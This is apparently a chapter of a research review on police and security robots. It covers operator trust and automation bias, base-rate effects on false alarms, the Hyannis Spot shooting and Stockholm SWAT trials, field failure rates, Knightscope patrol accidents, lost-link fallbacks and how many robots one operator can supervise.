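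*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compares how much people defer to robots and to other people. Over three months, 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in military simulations. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After hearing the adviser's recommendation, 48.8% of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 47.6% of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

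Only 21 cadets had the human adviser, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. The dilemma also has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how much advisers influenced the cadets, not whether the cadets trusted them too much. Still, some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a teammate.

### One true alert in 527

A patrol robot sends only occasional alerts, which creates a different problem. A hypothetical robot scans people entering a station, where one person in 10,000 is a threat. It flags 95% of those who are a threat (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of those who are not (its *false-alarm rate*).

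Among a million people, 100 would be threats, and the robot would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 people. Only 95 of the 50,090 alerts would be correct, or about one in 527.

The share of alerts that are correct is the detector's *positive predictive value*. Here it is about 0.19%, although a salesperson could truthfully call the detector 95% accurate. The value depends heavily on how common threats are, known as the *base rate*. For the same detector:

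| How common threats are | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 527 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 2 | 19 in 20 |

At the station, a more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught every threat, only one alert in 501 would be correct. To make half the alerts correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%.

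Requiring stronger evidence before the robot sends an alert reduces false alarms, but the robot then misses more threats. In the textbook model of signal detection, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, cutting this robot's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make it miss 42% of threats instead of 5%. One alert in 18 would be correct.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors give mostly false warnings when danger is rare, and that operators often respond to the warnings slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

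Guards at the station can easily learn to ignore the robot's alerts. If 10,000 people pass through in a day, the robot sends about 500 alerts, and usually at most one or two are real. A guard who checks them mostly finds harmless objects, such as commuters' umbrellas. If she dismisses an alert without looking, she is right 526 times out of 527, and she may never hear about the time she was wrong.

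Ignoring alerts may even be sensible. If each check takes two minutes, the operator spends over 17 hours checking for every real threat she finds. That is worthwhile for finding a bomb but not for catching a fare dodger. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to designers who don't consider the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person working with a detector may do better than a person working alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

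If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the person, the chance of a real threat rises from one in 527 to one in 29. If a third does too, the chance rises to about 41%. These figures hold only if the detectors make unrelated mistakes, and two programs analyzing the same video may well mistake the same umbrella for a rifle.

### When the robot finds nobody

False alarms make people slow to act on a robot's alerts, while missed detections make them stop relying on the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is there. The absence of an alert matters most when police use a robot to search a building for people before officers go in.

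In the last row of the table, police think it as likely as not that a suspect is inside a house. If the robot finds nobody, there is still a one in 20 chance that he is there. At the station, only about one unflagged person in 190,000 is a threat. Officers at the house should therefore believe the detector's alerts but be wary when it finds nobody, and officers at the station should do the reverse.

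Aroyo and colleagues describe an evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which participants in a realistic emergency had a strong tendency to follow a robot that had already behaved faultily, instead of the emergency signs. Neither this experiment nor those above had officers clear a building. An officer who has just watched a robot miss a room might also keep relying on it, but she has more training than the participants and more reason to be suspicious.

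### Which remedies work?

A common remedy is to have the software explain its advice. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this with predictive policing software, which flags places where crime is likely. Twelve retired Dutch officers and 180 online workers chose among these hotspots with the software's help. Some saw no explanation, while others saw text, a picture or both.

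Retired officers who saw an explanation with both text and a picture reported more trust in the software but made no better decisions. This result is weak because only 12 officers took part, about three in each of four groups. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited retirees partly because serving officers were hesitant to take part. No form of explanation in the study produced appropriate trust. Earlier experiments they cite had mixed results, and in one by Yang and colleagues, visual explanations did help people rely on a classifier appropriately.

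The written explanations in the Dutch experiment already included a confidence percentage, so displaying one is evidently not enough. A guard who reads "95% confident" on an alert will be badly misled if only one such alert in 527 is real. It might help more to show her how many past alerts of that kind, at that place and hour, turned out to be correct, which a security firm could work out from its own records. Attaching a video clip to the alert would probably help too, because people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them quickly.

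Teaching operators how a robot fails has somewhat better support. Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which faults that people knew about in advance did not necessarily reduce their trust, perhaps because the failures were then predictable. Such teaching should help prevent disuse, but it doesn't follow that people catch more of the robot's mistakes.

Operators may need to see a robot make mistakes to learn how far to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A consistently accurate robot may therefore leave its operators less prepared for its mistakes. A firm could stage intrusions, suppress the robot's alerts for half of them, and compare how many its guards catch with and without an alert. Guards who respond to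 the alerts for the other half would also find an intruder there.

Asking officers to make their own judgement before they see a robot's advice may not stop them from deferring to it. Holbrook's participants judged first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Nobody in those experiments saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first made participants any less likely to defer. It does give a department a record of officers' first answers to compare later with the robot's and with what actually happened.

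A stronger version makes people think harder before they can use the advice. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust this way in a task about planning healthy meals. For life-or-death decisions, Holbrook and colleagues suggest either requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or showing it only on request. Police departments could try both in training exercises, though an enforced delay has drawbacks in an emergency.

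An officer's first judgement may also become less independent over time. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Officers may also use advice selectively. Selten and colleagues, cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, found that police officers follow AI recommendations that fit their intuitive professional judgement. An officer who follows a robot's advice only when it matches her own view becomes more confident but no more accurate.

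Supervisors could check samples of these decisions, if they have the time. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), participants in a British discussion of AI that reviews police body-camera video suggested such spot checks, but some worried that supervisors lacked the resources to do them well, which would increase over-reliance on the AI. Random checks also reveal common errors sooner than rare ones. A supervisor who reviewed 20 random alerts a week from the station robot would see about two real threats a year. She would soon know that nearly all the alerts were false, but would need many years to learn how often guards dismiss a real one. With two staged intruders a week, she would have a rough answer in a few months.

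## What fails when robot and operator are under stress?

In a standoff, a police robot can lose its radio link, its footing, its power or its view of the suspect, and the officer driving it can lose track of where it is. In the best-documented case, at Hyannis in Massachusetts, police lost one robot and nobody was killed. Early measurements of field robots found a failure every 6 to 20 hours of use, but those robots were older and mostly used in harsher places than a family home. Operators are harder to study, partly because trials with police involved so little real danger. Patrol robots have had a different kind of accident, including one in which a robot seems to have worked as its owners set it up but still left a woman without help.

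### The Hyannis standoff

At noon on 6 March 2024, three state bomb squad troopers came to Hyannis, a village in Barnstable, to help the local SWAT team find a hostage-taker armed with a rifle inside a house. They brought a Spot robot dog and two PackBots, small robots on tracks. The fullest account of what followed is the Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024).

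John Ragosa, the trooper operating Spot, walked it through the top two floors and found nobody. In the basement he checked a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle. The man knocked the robot over and started up the stairs. He didn't know that a Spot can right itself. Ragosa got it back on its feet and sent it up the stairs behind him. When the man noticed, he knocked it over again and raised his rifle towards it, and Ragosa lost the connection. Troopers later found that the man had shot the robot three times. He also fired at a PackBot outside but hit a swimming pool.

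Spot's software worked out how to get the robot up off the floor. Ragosa chose which rooms to search and decided to follow an armed man upstairs. Other officers tried to negotiate. The robots did not end the standoff, which lasted seven hours (Cristantiello, 2024, *‘Robot dog’ damaged by bullets during armed standoff in Barnstable*). When negotiations failed, police brought in an armoured vehicle with a demolition tool and used tear gas, and the man came out.

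Kelly writes that police deployed Spot to corner the man, but the State Police say it was searching for him when he appeared unexpectedly. The robot was still useful because it let officers learn, without going into the basement, that he was there, holding a rifle and heading upstairs.

The State Police say the robot may have kept an officer out of a gunfight. This is uncertain because, without a robot, police might have used tear gas earlier instead of sending anyone in. There were also no similar cases to compare it with. Boston Dynamics told a local station that this was the first time anyone had shot a Spot, according to CBS News' *Wounded Boston Dynamics robot may have saved "real dog" or officer* (2024).

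When the link dropped, the tablet would have looked much the same whether the cause was a broken radio, a flat battery or three bullets. The troopers had a strong clue because they had just seen a rifle pointing at the camera. If the picture had vanished a minute earlier, they would have had to guess whether the robot was damaged or just out of range. Their knowledge of where the man was also went out of date quickly. Someone walking at one metre per second can be 20 metres away in 20 seconds, far enough to reach most rooms in a house.

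### From the van to the last room

Most failures have more mundane causes than gunfire. Lundberg and Christensen describe a range of them from a trial in Stockholm in *Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies*. Starting in December 2006, one of the eight teams in the city's SWAT unit kept a PackBot Scout for five months. The team received one day of training, appointed two operators and used the robot on real missions when the team saw fit. The researchers then interviewed both operators.

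The first problem was that the team left the robot behind on missions with fewer than five officers, about half of its missions, because it had no one to spare as a driver. The unit's other seven teams had no robot, so the unit had one available only about 10% of the time.

The robot and its control unit also sometimes failed to connect. Lundberg and Christensen suspected the laptop, which did not work properly after being in standby. Its "on" button put it into standby and the escape key turned it off, so an officer who pressed "on" to restart it could have caused the fault. The keys had no backlight, which made them hard to use in the dark.

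Stairs can keep a robot from reaching the right room. The PackBot's tracks handled most obstacles except spiral staircases, and the only real mission of the trial included one. Legs help with stairs but can slip, and Kelly reports that Boston Dynamics recently added a mode for slippery surfaces. A robot that falls on a staircase may also block the officers behind it.

Walls weaken the radio signal. The Stockholm operators found the range good enough for flats, which they searched most often, because they could drive the robot from the stairwell or a neighbour's flat. Soldiers who had tested the robot wanted more range. A weak link can be more dangerous than a lost one if the video freezes or arrives late, because the operator may still see an empty corridor after someone has entered it. A clock on the screen showing the age of the picture would help.

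The operators called the video fairly adequate, but the camera could not tilt. To look up, they had to raise the front of the robot on its flippers, which took time. They also wanted a zoom and a rear camera for reversing out of narrow spaces. Even with a sharp picture, a camera that covers 90 degrees misses three quarters of the robot's surroundings, and the operator can't hear a floorboard creak behind the robot.

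Battery life limits how long a robot can operate. The PackBot Scout ran for about three hours on a battery, so it would have needed 15 batteries to last through one 44-hour negotiation in Stockholm. Ragosa gets 90 minutes from a Spot. At that rate, a robot used continuously for the seven hours at Hyannis would have needed five batteries. Each change means bringing the robot out or sending someone in. A team can make a battery last longer by parking the robot where it can watch a door, but then the team can see only that door.

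The Stockholm robot had no two-way audio, which the operators noticed immediately. They thought a robot would be most useful in negotiations, where it could carry in a phone, deliver food or cigarettes, and let police see the suspect's mood and weapons. Without a microphone and speaker, it could do only part of that job.

Finally, somebody has to recover the robot. At Hyannis, it stayed in the basement until investigators had documented the scene. Ragosa took it to Boston Dynamics the next day, and the company wanted to keep it for research. The squad had one Spot instead of two until the replacement arrived.

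### How often do field robots break down?

The classic data are about 20 years old and come from *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), which classified 44 failures from 13 studies of ground robots in military operations and urban search and rescue. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. Physical failures came most often from the control system and the *effectors*, the parts that move the robot or handle things. Short radio range in cities and too little bandwidth were also common problems.

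Carlson looked at human failures too, and separated slips from mistakes. An operator makes a slip when she means to press "stop" but hits the key beside it, and a mistake when she presses "stop" because she wrongly thinks the robot is about to hit a wall. Slips were more common, and better controls and more practice can prevent many of them.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study followed the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another covered two years of regular use of 13 robots, and the other eight were field tests. The studies mix short, harsh missions with ordinary use, and none examined police standoffs. Rubble is harder on a PackBot than a hallway is. Using these numbers for a Spot or a drone built in 2026 would be a mistake, but the arithmetic still applies.

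Suppose a robot has a mean time between failures of 24 hours and fails at a constant rate. Write *m* for the mean time between failures and *t* for the length of the mission. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − e^(−t/m) = 1 − e^(−3/24) ≈ 12%

for a three-hour mission. The same formula gives the rest of this table:

| Mean time between failures | Chance of a failure in 3 hours | Chance of a failure in 7 hours |
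|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 39% | 69% |
| 20 hours | 14% | 30% |
| 24 hours | 12% | 25% |
| 300 hours | 1% | 2% |

A squad that wants 99% of its three-hour missions to finish without a failure needs a robot that averages about 300 hours between failures. It should ask the manufacturer for the robot's average and what counts as a failure.

A constant failure rate means that a robot that has worked for two hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a fresh one. This assumption is convenient but probably wrong for police work. A robot climbing a wet staircase is under more strain than one watching a door, and it may have to make that climb in the same ten minutes that it faces a gunman. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (2005) proposes a way to vary the failure rate with operating conditions. A police squad could roughly approximate this by keeping separate records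 for climbing, driving and waiting.

A spare robot helps less when the same problem can disable both robots. If each has a 12% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, both fail only about 1.4% of the time. But robots in the same house are surrounded by the same thick walls and may use the same radio channel. At Hyannis, the same gunman also shot at two of the three robots.

In two of the studies Carlson examined, two-thirds of robot failures could be repaired in the field, but a technician can't replace a track in a basement where there is a gunman. In another study, 94% of failures meant the robot couldn't continue its task until it was repaired.

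A robot can also be under repair when it is needed. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) cites earlier research in which field robots were unavailable about half the time. If a robot also had a 12% chance of failing during a three-hour mission, a squad with one robot would complete the mission as planned only 44% of the time (0.5 × 0.88). Most of the shortfall comes from the robot being unavailable at the start, so a spare or a fast repair contract might be worth more than a better robot.

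### Why operators lose track

An operator has good *situation awareness* if she knows what is around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone in the room learns much of this by looking around and listening. A teleoperator has to work it out from a small picture, and delay, workload and time pressure all make that harder.

Delay makes the robot respond to a situation that has already changed. Suppose the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react, and her command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. In that one second, a PackBot Scout travels 3.7 metres at its top speed, or 0.5 metres if she drives it at half a metre per second. Sensible operators therefore drive slowly, or move a little and wait for the video to catch up, which protects the robot but leaves less time for the search.

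Workload is a problem because driving the robot and searching compete for the operator's attention. An operator who is lining the robot up with a doorway may not notice a shoe behind the sofa. In *I call shotgun!*, more than 100 novices used a robot for a search and detection task. They did better when the robot drove with their help than when they drove with the robot's help. Operators who concentrated on searching and gave the robot only occasional directions did best.

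Emergency responders prefer to teleoperate robots for almost every response task, according to *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, from the American rescue robotics centre CRASAR. Responders have little time and disasters are unpredictable, so they want to see what the robot sees and change the plan immediately.

These findings can be reconciled. Responders value a live picture and the freedom to investigate anything odd, and neither requires them to steer the robot around every obstacle. A robot that drives itself but responds at once to a new direction could offer both. However, the novices faced nothing like the threat of an armed person, so the advantage may not carry over to a standoff.

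Even when software drives a robot, people take over when things get difficult. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 real-world search missions, operators stepped in to send robots to promising areas and to steer them through places where they were likely to go wrong. Operators trusted the robots more after watching them work alone, but did not always understand what the robots were doing. An officer who takes the controls in a tight corridor after ten minutes of watching has to work out which way the robot is facing and why it stopped before she can do anything useful.

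Time pressure makes people skip checks. If a room takes 40 seconds to search properly, a 12-room house takes eight minutes. When the commander wants an answer in four minutes, the operator can search half the rooms properly or rush through all of them. Either choice may be reasonable, but "I saw nobody" then means much less than it would after a full search. The operator should report which rooms she checked and how well, because officers who hear only "clear" will rely on the search too much.

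Stress may affect what officers hear as well as what they see. The National Science Foundation funding summary *Mitigating Risks in Future Police Work through Social Telerobotic Communication* says that the stress of an emergency can keep officers from properly interpreting words and emotions, and that working through remote devices can make communication worse. The summary explains why researchers should study the problem, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

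The operator also has to share what she knows with everyone else. Jones and Hinds studied police SWAT teams in the field to learn how leaders maintain a shared understanding of the situation across a scattered team, and used what they saw to design a system for coordinating several robots. The tactical commander was central to maintaining that understanding. According to Hoffman's (2003) *A Reading of Hank Jones and Pamela Hinds' Extreme Work Teams*, the commander starts building it in training and in the briefing, then passes information between units during the mission.

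A robot gives that commander another stream of information to handle, and in an awkward form. If a house has two staircases, "He's on the stairs" doesn't tell an officer outside which one. A shared screen, like the one Spot teams can use, saves some talking, but it can also draw everyone's attention to the one part of the house the robot is facing.

### What the SWAT trials found

Lundberg and Christensen chose a SWAT unit to study people in real danger. Their earlier work had followed soldiers on exercises, where nobody expects to die. The plan only partly worked, because the unit used the robot on just one real mission in five months, to watch a suspected bomb outside a flat and show the bomb squad what was there. The operators also said they didn't feel particularly endangered in their work, and named emergency driving and car chases as its most dangerous part.

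From that one mission, Lundberg and Christensen estimated that the whole unit could use a robot about 20 times a year. One of the operators guessed about once a week. A single event can't support either figure, because if missions come up at random, one use in the trial is consistent with a true rate from less than one to more than 100 a year.

The operators' opinions are more informative than the count, although there were only two operators, both from the same team. They were broadly satisfied with the robot, but both said night-vision goggles were more useful. They thought the robot was too slow for an assault, and said SWAT officers like immediate results and might not wait for a robot even when it would be safer. In a parallel army trial, soldiers saw slowing down the unit as the main risk of using a robot in a city (Lundberg, Reinhold and Christensen, 2007, *Results from a long-term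 study of a portable field robot*).

The Stockholm team also tested a siren on the robot, meant to overwhelm a hostage-taker while officers came in. It was about as loud as a siren can be without damaging hearing, and the police wore ear protection. The officer playing the hostage-taker had instructions to shoot at the police, and he managed to do so despite the noise. The hostage put his fingers in his ears. This was one test with one man who knew an attack was coming, but it is a reason not to assume that a distraction will disable someone.

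The robot's position in the team seems to matter. *Discoveries from integrating robots into SWAT team training exercises* (Bethel, Carruth and Garrison, 2012) describes two field evaluations in which a robot entered either ahead of SWAT officers or behind them. Officers preferred it in front, where they rated it as more helpful and trustworthy and said they felt less stressed and pressured.

At least two explanations fit the ratings. A robot in front meets the danger first, so officers have a good reason to relax. A robot behind them is a heavy machine they can't see, and they may worry about it running into them or blocking the way out. Neither explanation shows whether officers searched better, which would require counting the hidden people and weapons they found in each arrangement.

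Bethel and colleagues also compared two robots in the front position. Officers' survey answers did not differ between the robots, but in the discussion afterwards they strongly preferred the Husky A200, which was slower, more rugged and more reliable. At least in training, then, officers may accept a slow robot if the alternative is one that breaks down. The survey missed this preference, which is a reason to follow questionnaires with discussion.

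Swedish SWAT teams usually study the scene of a planned raid in detail beforehand, and Lundberg and Christensen note that Jones, Rock and colleagues (2002) reported the same in *Autonomous Robots in SWAT Applications*. A robot probably adds most on an emergency call, when nobody has had time to draw a floor plan, but that is also when the team has had the least time to set up the robot.

Carruth and Bethel (2017), in *Challenges with the Integration of Robotics into Tactical Team Operations*, argue that a fully integrated robot would understand the scene and the team's tactics well enough to take part with little direct communication. Officers already do this when one sees another turn left and covers the right. A teleoperated robot can't respond to the team this way, so its operator has to watch the team, the screen and the controls at once. Until robots can do more of this themselves, the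 cheapest improvement may be to have a second officer talk to the team while the first drives, if the team already has at least five people.

### Patrol accidents

Patrol robots rarely encounter gunmen, but they spend thousands of hours among people with no training in dealing with them. As far as outsiders can tell, three well-known accidents involving Knightscope's K5 had quite different causes.

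A Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, on 7 July 2016. According to his mother, the 300-pound (136 kg) robot hit his head, knocked him down and kept going. It ran over his right foot, which swelled. In a statement reproduced in Crowe (2016), *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, Knightscope said that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, that he ran backwards into it, and that it then stopped. The company also said the robot's sensors registered no vibration and its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle.

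The missing vibration alert supports Knightscope's account only if the sensor would reliably detect a toddler's foot. If it wouldn't, the robot could have run over the child without recording an alert. Knightscope could have tested the sensor with a padded dummy. Video of the collision might also have settled whether the robot ran over him.

Both accounts leave the same design problem, because a clear path is a poor test of whether a robot can safely carry on after hitting somebody. Knightscope itself said the robot resumed its patrol once the child's guardians had picked him up and the path was clear. The shopping centre was more cautious and withdrew its K5s while it investigated, according to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016).

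Knightscope also pointed to more than 35,000 hours of operation without a reported incident, which is a short record for a fleet. By 2019 the company had more than 70 robots, which would reach 35,000 hours in three weeks if they all ran day and night. A rate of one injured child per 35,000 hours would then mean about 17 injured children a year. One accident is far too few to estimate the rate, but the calculation shows that much more operating experience is needed to call such a robot safe.

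In the second accident, in 2017, a Knightscope K5 fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., but nobody was hurt. Knightscope joked about the heat, and its chief executive said the company was investigating and would send a new robot for free, according to 404 Media. The company has not published a cause. The sensors might have missed the edge, the wheels might have slipped, or the map might have been wrong. Each fault would need a different repair, so other operators don't know what to fix on their own robots.

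The third failure was organisational. In 2019, during the Huntington Park trial, a fight broke out near the K5, and a visitor, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button repeatedly. It told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, asking people to keep the park clean. A companion called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head.

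The police chief explained in NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) that the button was not yet connected to the police. Calls and live video went to Knightscope instead. He said this was why the department wasn't advertising these features, and the park had no signs saying what the robot did. But the robot had "POLICE" written on it and a button that people could press, which suggested fairly clearly that it could be used to call the police. Since button presses didn't reach the police, they probably explain little of the rise in other police activity in the park that year.

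This failure did not require a broken sensor or motor. Neither better navigation nor a longer mean time between failures would have helped Guebara. The police could have prevented it by covering the button until it worked, or by posting a sign telling people to call 911. Before a site opens to the public, someone should press every button on the robot and check who answers.

Passers-by cause smaller problems. At a campus in Tempe, Arizona, a man filmed himself outwitting a Daxbot that had ordered him to leave. He told reporters that the robots later stopped shouting at trespassers and would instead stop, look at him and continue very slowly. Nobody was hurt, but regular visitors can learn a patrol robot's habits, and some of them may intend harm.

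### Stop, hold, return or hand over

Designers can't prevent every failure, so they have to choose what the robot does when one happens. The main options each suit some failures and make others worse:

| Fallback | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A wheeled or tracked robot near people | It may block a staircase or exit; a drone would fall, and a legged robot may collapse |
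| Hold position | A brief loss of the link | It uses battery, and the robot may be in a dangerous place |
| Return | The robot knows the way, the way is clear and it has enough power | It moves with nobody watching, perhaps towards officers |
| Hand over to a person | The link works and somebody is ready | The person needs time to understand the situation |

When a slow wheeled robot loses its link to the operator, stopping is the natural choice. An engineer can add a timer that stops the robot if it receives no command or "still connected" signal for, say, one second. At half a metre per second, the robot travels about 50 centimetres before the timer triggers. A shorter limit is safer for people nearby, but the robot will stop more often for brief signal losses, perhaps halfway through a doorway. The stop has to work on board, because a remote stop button needs the same link that has just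 failed.

A legged robot needs power to stand, so cutting Spot's motors on a staircase does not hold it still. If the robot is undamaged, holding still is better than cutting the motors. If it has lost its balance, a controlled sit is probably better than a fall onto anyone below.

A drone that loses its control link can hover while it tries to reconnect, but it must keep enough power to fly home. If a drone has 20 minutes of battery, is working four minutes' flight from base and must land with three minutes in reserve, it has to turn back 13 minutes after take-off. If the link drops at minute 12 and the drone hovers for five minutes, it will run out of power before it reaches base. It should hover for at most one minute, then return at a height where it won't hit anything.

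Returning after a lost link is less attractive for a ground robot in a standoff. An officer in a dark hallway who hears the robot coming up the stairs may mistake it for the suspect, and the team loses its view of the door the robot was watching. A robot that loses its link in a basement should usually stay where it is, unless the team agreed beforehand that it would return and everyone knows the route.

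An operator can't take over a robot when the link is down, and even with a good link she needs several seconds to find out what is happening. If the robot keeps moving during the handover, she loses the time she needs to solve the problem. The robot should therefore stop or hold first and then ask for help, sending a few seconds of recent video and a plain reason such as "left wheel stuck".

The team also needs a fallback. Before Spot enters a house, the commander can decide how long to wait if the link is lost, who will watch the stairs, and when to stop relying on the suspect's last known position. At Hyannis, the police had a second robot outside, a SWAT team and tear gas, so they could continue without Spot. A squad that plans to enter because the robot will be watching the bedroom should also decide what to do if the screen goes black as the first officer steps inside.

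A patrol robot that has hit someone should stop and stay stopped until a person has checked both the injured person and the machine. If nobody answers the robot's emergency button within a few seconds, it should call the emergency services directly, and the robot should stay with the caller instead of finishing its round.

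## How many robots can one person supervise?

Experimental estimates range from about two to twelve robots per person, depending on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes. American regulators typically let one police pilot fly up to four drones at once. The right number also depends on how long an alert can wait, so a fleet that one person can supervise when the robots are finding lost bags may be far too large when they are answering calls for help.

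### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A robot's *neglect time* is how long it can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its *interaction time* is how long a person takes to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits Olsen and Goodrich with combining the two into a measure called *fan-out*, the number of similar robots that one operator can manage effectively:

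fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a patrol robot works alone for 14 minutes and then needs one minute of help, its operator can use those 14 minutes to help 14 other robots for a minute each. She can therefore supervise 15 robots in total, a fan-out of 15.

In practice people manage fewer. Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), and they expected that number to depend heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue experiment when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't, so each robot took up about 43% of a person's time with planning and 60% without. The number of robots one person could supervise in searching a house for a gunman is probably closer to two than to eight.

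Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise. It can be high because the robots are capable, or only because they never request human input. One officer at the central platform for Hangzhou's traffic robots could nominally supervise hundreds of them, because they issue warnings without requesting approval.

### When several robots need help at once

The formula assumes that robots need attention one at a time, but two alerts may arrive together after ten quiet minutes, and one then has to wait. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, but warns that such averages do not establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

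Queueing theory can estimate the waits. Suppose ten patrol robots each need attention every 15 minutes on average, at random moments, and each alert takes an average of 60 seconds, with some much quicker and others much slower. That makes 40 alerts and 40 minutes of work an hour, so the operator is busy 67% of the time. If she takes alerts in order, the average wait before she starts on one is:

handling time × busy share ÷ idle share = 1 minute × 0.667 ÷ 0.333 = 2 minutes

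The same formula gives the waits for other fleets:

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30 seconds | 1% |
| 10 | 67% | 2 minutes | 13% |
| 12 | 80% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 14 | 93% | 14 minutes | 67% |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from ten robots to fourteen increases the operator's work by 40% but makes the average wait seven times as long. The operator has 20 spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog when supervising ten robots, but only four when supervising fourteen. With fifteen robots, the maximum under the fan-out formula, she has no spare time.

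A two-minute delay doesn't matter for an alert about a lost umbrella, and 14 minutes is usually tolerable, although the owner may have left by then. Two minutes of silence is already bad for someone who has pressed a robot's help button. She may decide that the button doesn't work, and an assault can be over in less time. By 14 minutes, the operator can do little more than find out what happened.

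These figures assume that the robots keep sending alerts while earlier alerts wait, which is reasonable for cameras that keep recording. If each robot instead stops after an alert and sends nothing more until the operator has dealt with it, the average wait with fourteen robots is a little over two minutes, but two or three robots are standing still at any moment. A shift that begins with no backlog would also take many hours to build up to the 14-minute average. But real alerts come in bunches. Three robots may all report the same fight, and a rainstorm may set off false alerts from every camera at once.

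### Watching and switching

An operator who waits for alerts will miss whatever the robots miss, so a department may want her to watch the video too. But people watching for rare events become less likely to notice them as the session goes on, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

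In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions. Adding robots is therefore not a useful way to relieve a supervisor's boredom.

Switching between scenes also takes time, because the operator has to work out what is happening around each robot. To choose fleet sizes for a drone study, *FleetScape* (2026) estimated that taking manual control of a drone took about 38 seconds, including five for the pilot to understand its situation. Five extra seconds per alert would raise the average wait in the ten-robot example from two minutes to nearly three. With fourteen robots, the operator would have slightly more than 60 minutes of work an hour, so the queue would keep growing.

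Performance can drop even with small fleets. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots in parallel as they worked among cluttered objects. This took much less of the person's time than guiding them one by one, but the robots succeeded less often and spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for input.

### A video tool designed with police

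*Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a police control room. It began with five serving officers in Virginia, who worked in patrol, dispatch, investigation or supervision and had 7 to 22 years' experience. They rated events that a patrol robot might see, then described in interviews how they use video.

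Four of the five described spending hours scanning footage, often at 8 or 16 times normal speed. A detective who might need 15 seconds of footage from three or four hours said, "I can't blink, or I'll miss it." The same detective could open four videos at once but couldn't fully make sense of each. Officers also had to switch between systems that did not share a map or clock.

Zhou and colleagues turned the interviews into six requirements:

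- explanations of why the software flagged an event, with event types that suit the local agency
- automatic detection of events, so that officers needn't watch everything
- one overview of all the videos, with urgent events first
- a shared map and timeline
- search by appearance, such as shoes or the colour of a car
- notes and cases that officers can pass on between shifts

They then built a tool to meet them. To test it, they filmed 22 student actors staging 156 events among ordinary passers-by on a university campus. The 20 videos covered ten routes by day and by night. A single robot recorded the videos on different days to simulate ten robots.

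The tool found 66.3% of the video segments that contained an event, and 47.3% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.0, the Google model it runs on, was correct in 69.6% of its flags but found only 35.9% of the events. The researchers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer events, but the tool still missed nearly half of the daytime segments with events.

Those rates imply that it flagged about a third of the segments in which nothing happened. A new segment began every 25 seconds, so on an uneventful patrol each robot would produce around 50 false flags an hour, and ten robots would produce about eight a minute. If an officer needed five seconds to dismiss each one, dismissing them all would take 40 seconds of every minute. Merging neighbouring flags would reduce their number. But about a third of the test segments contained an event, far more than on a real patrol, so a much smaller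 share of flags would be correct in use. Nearly all the station robot's alerts were false for the same reason.

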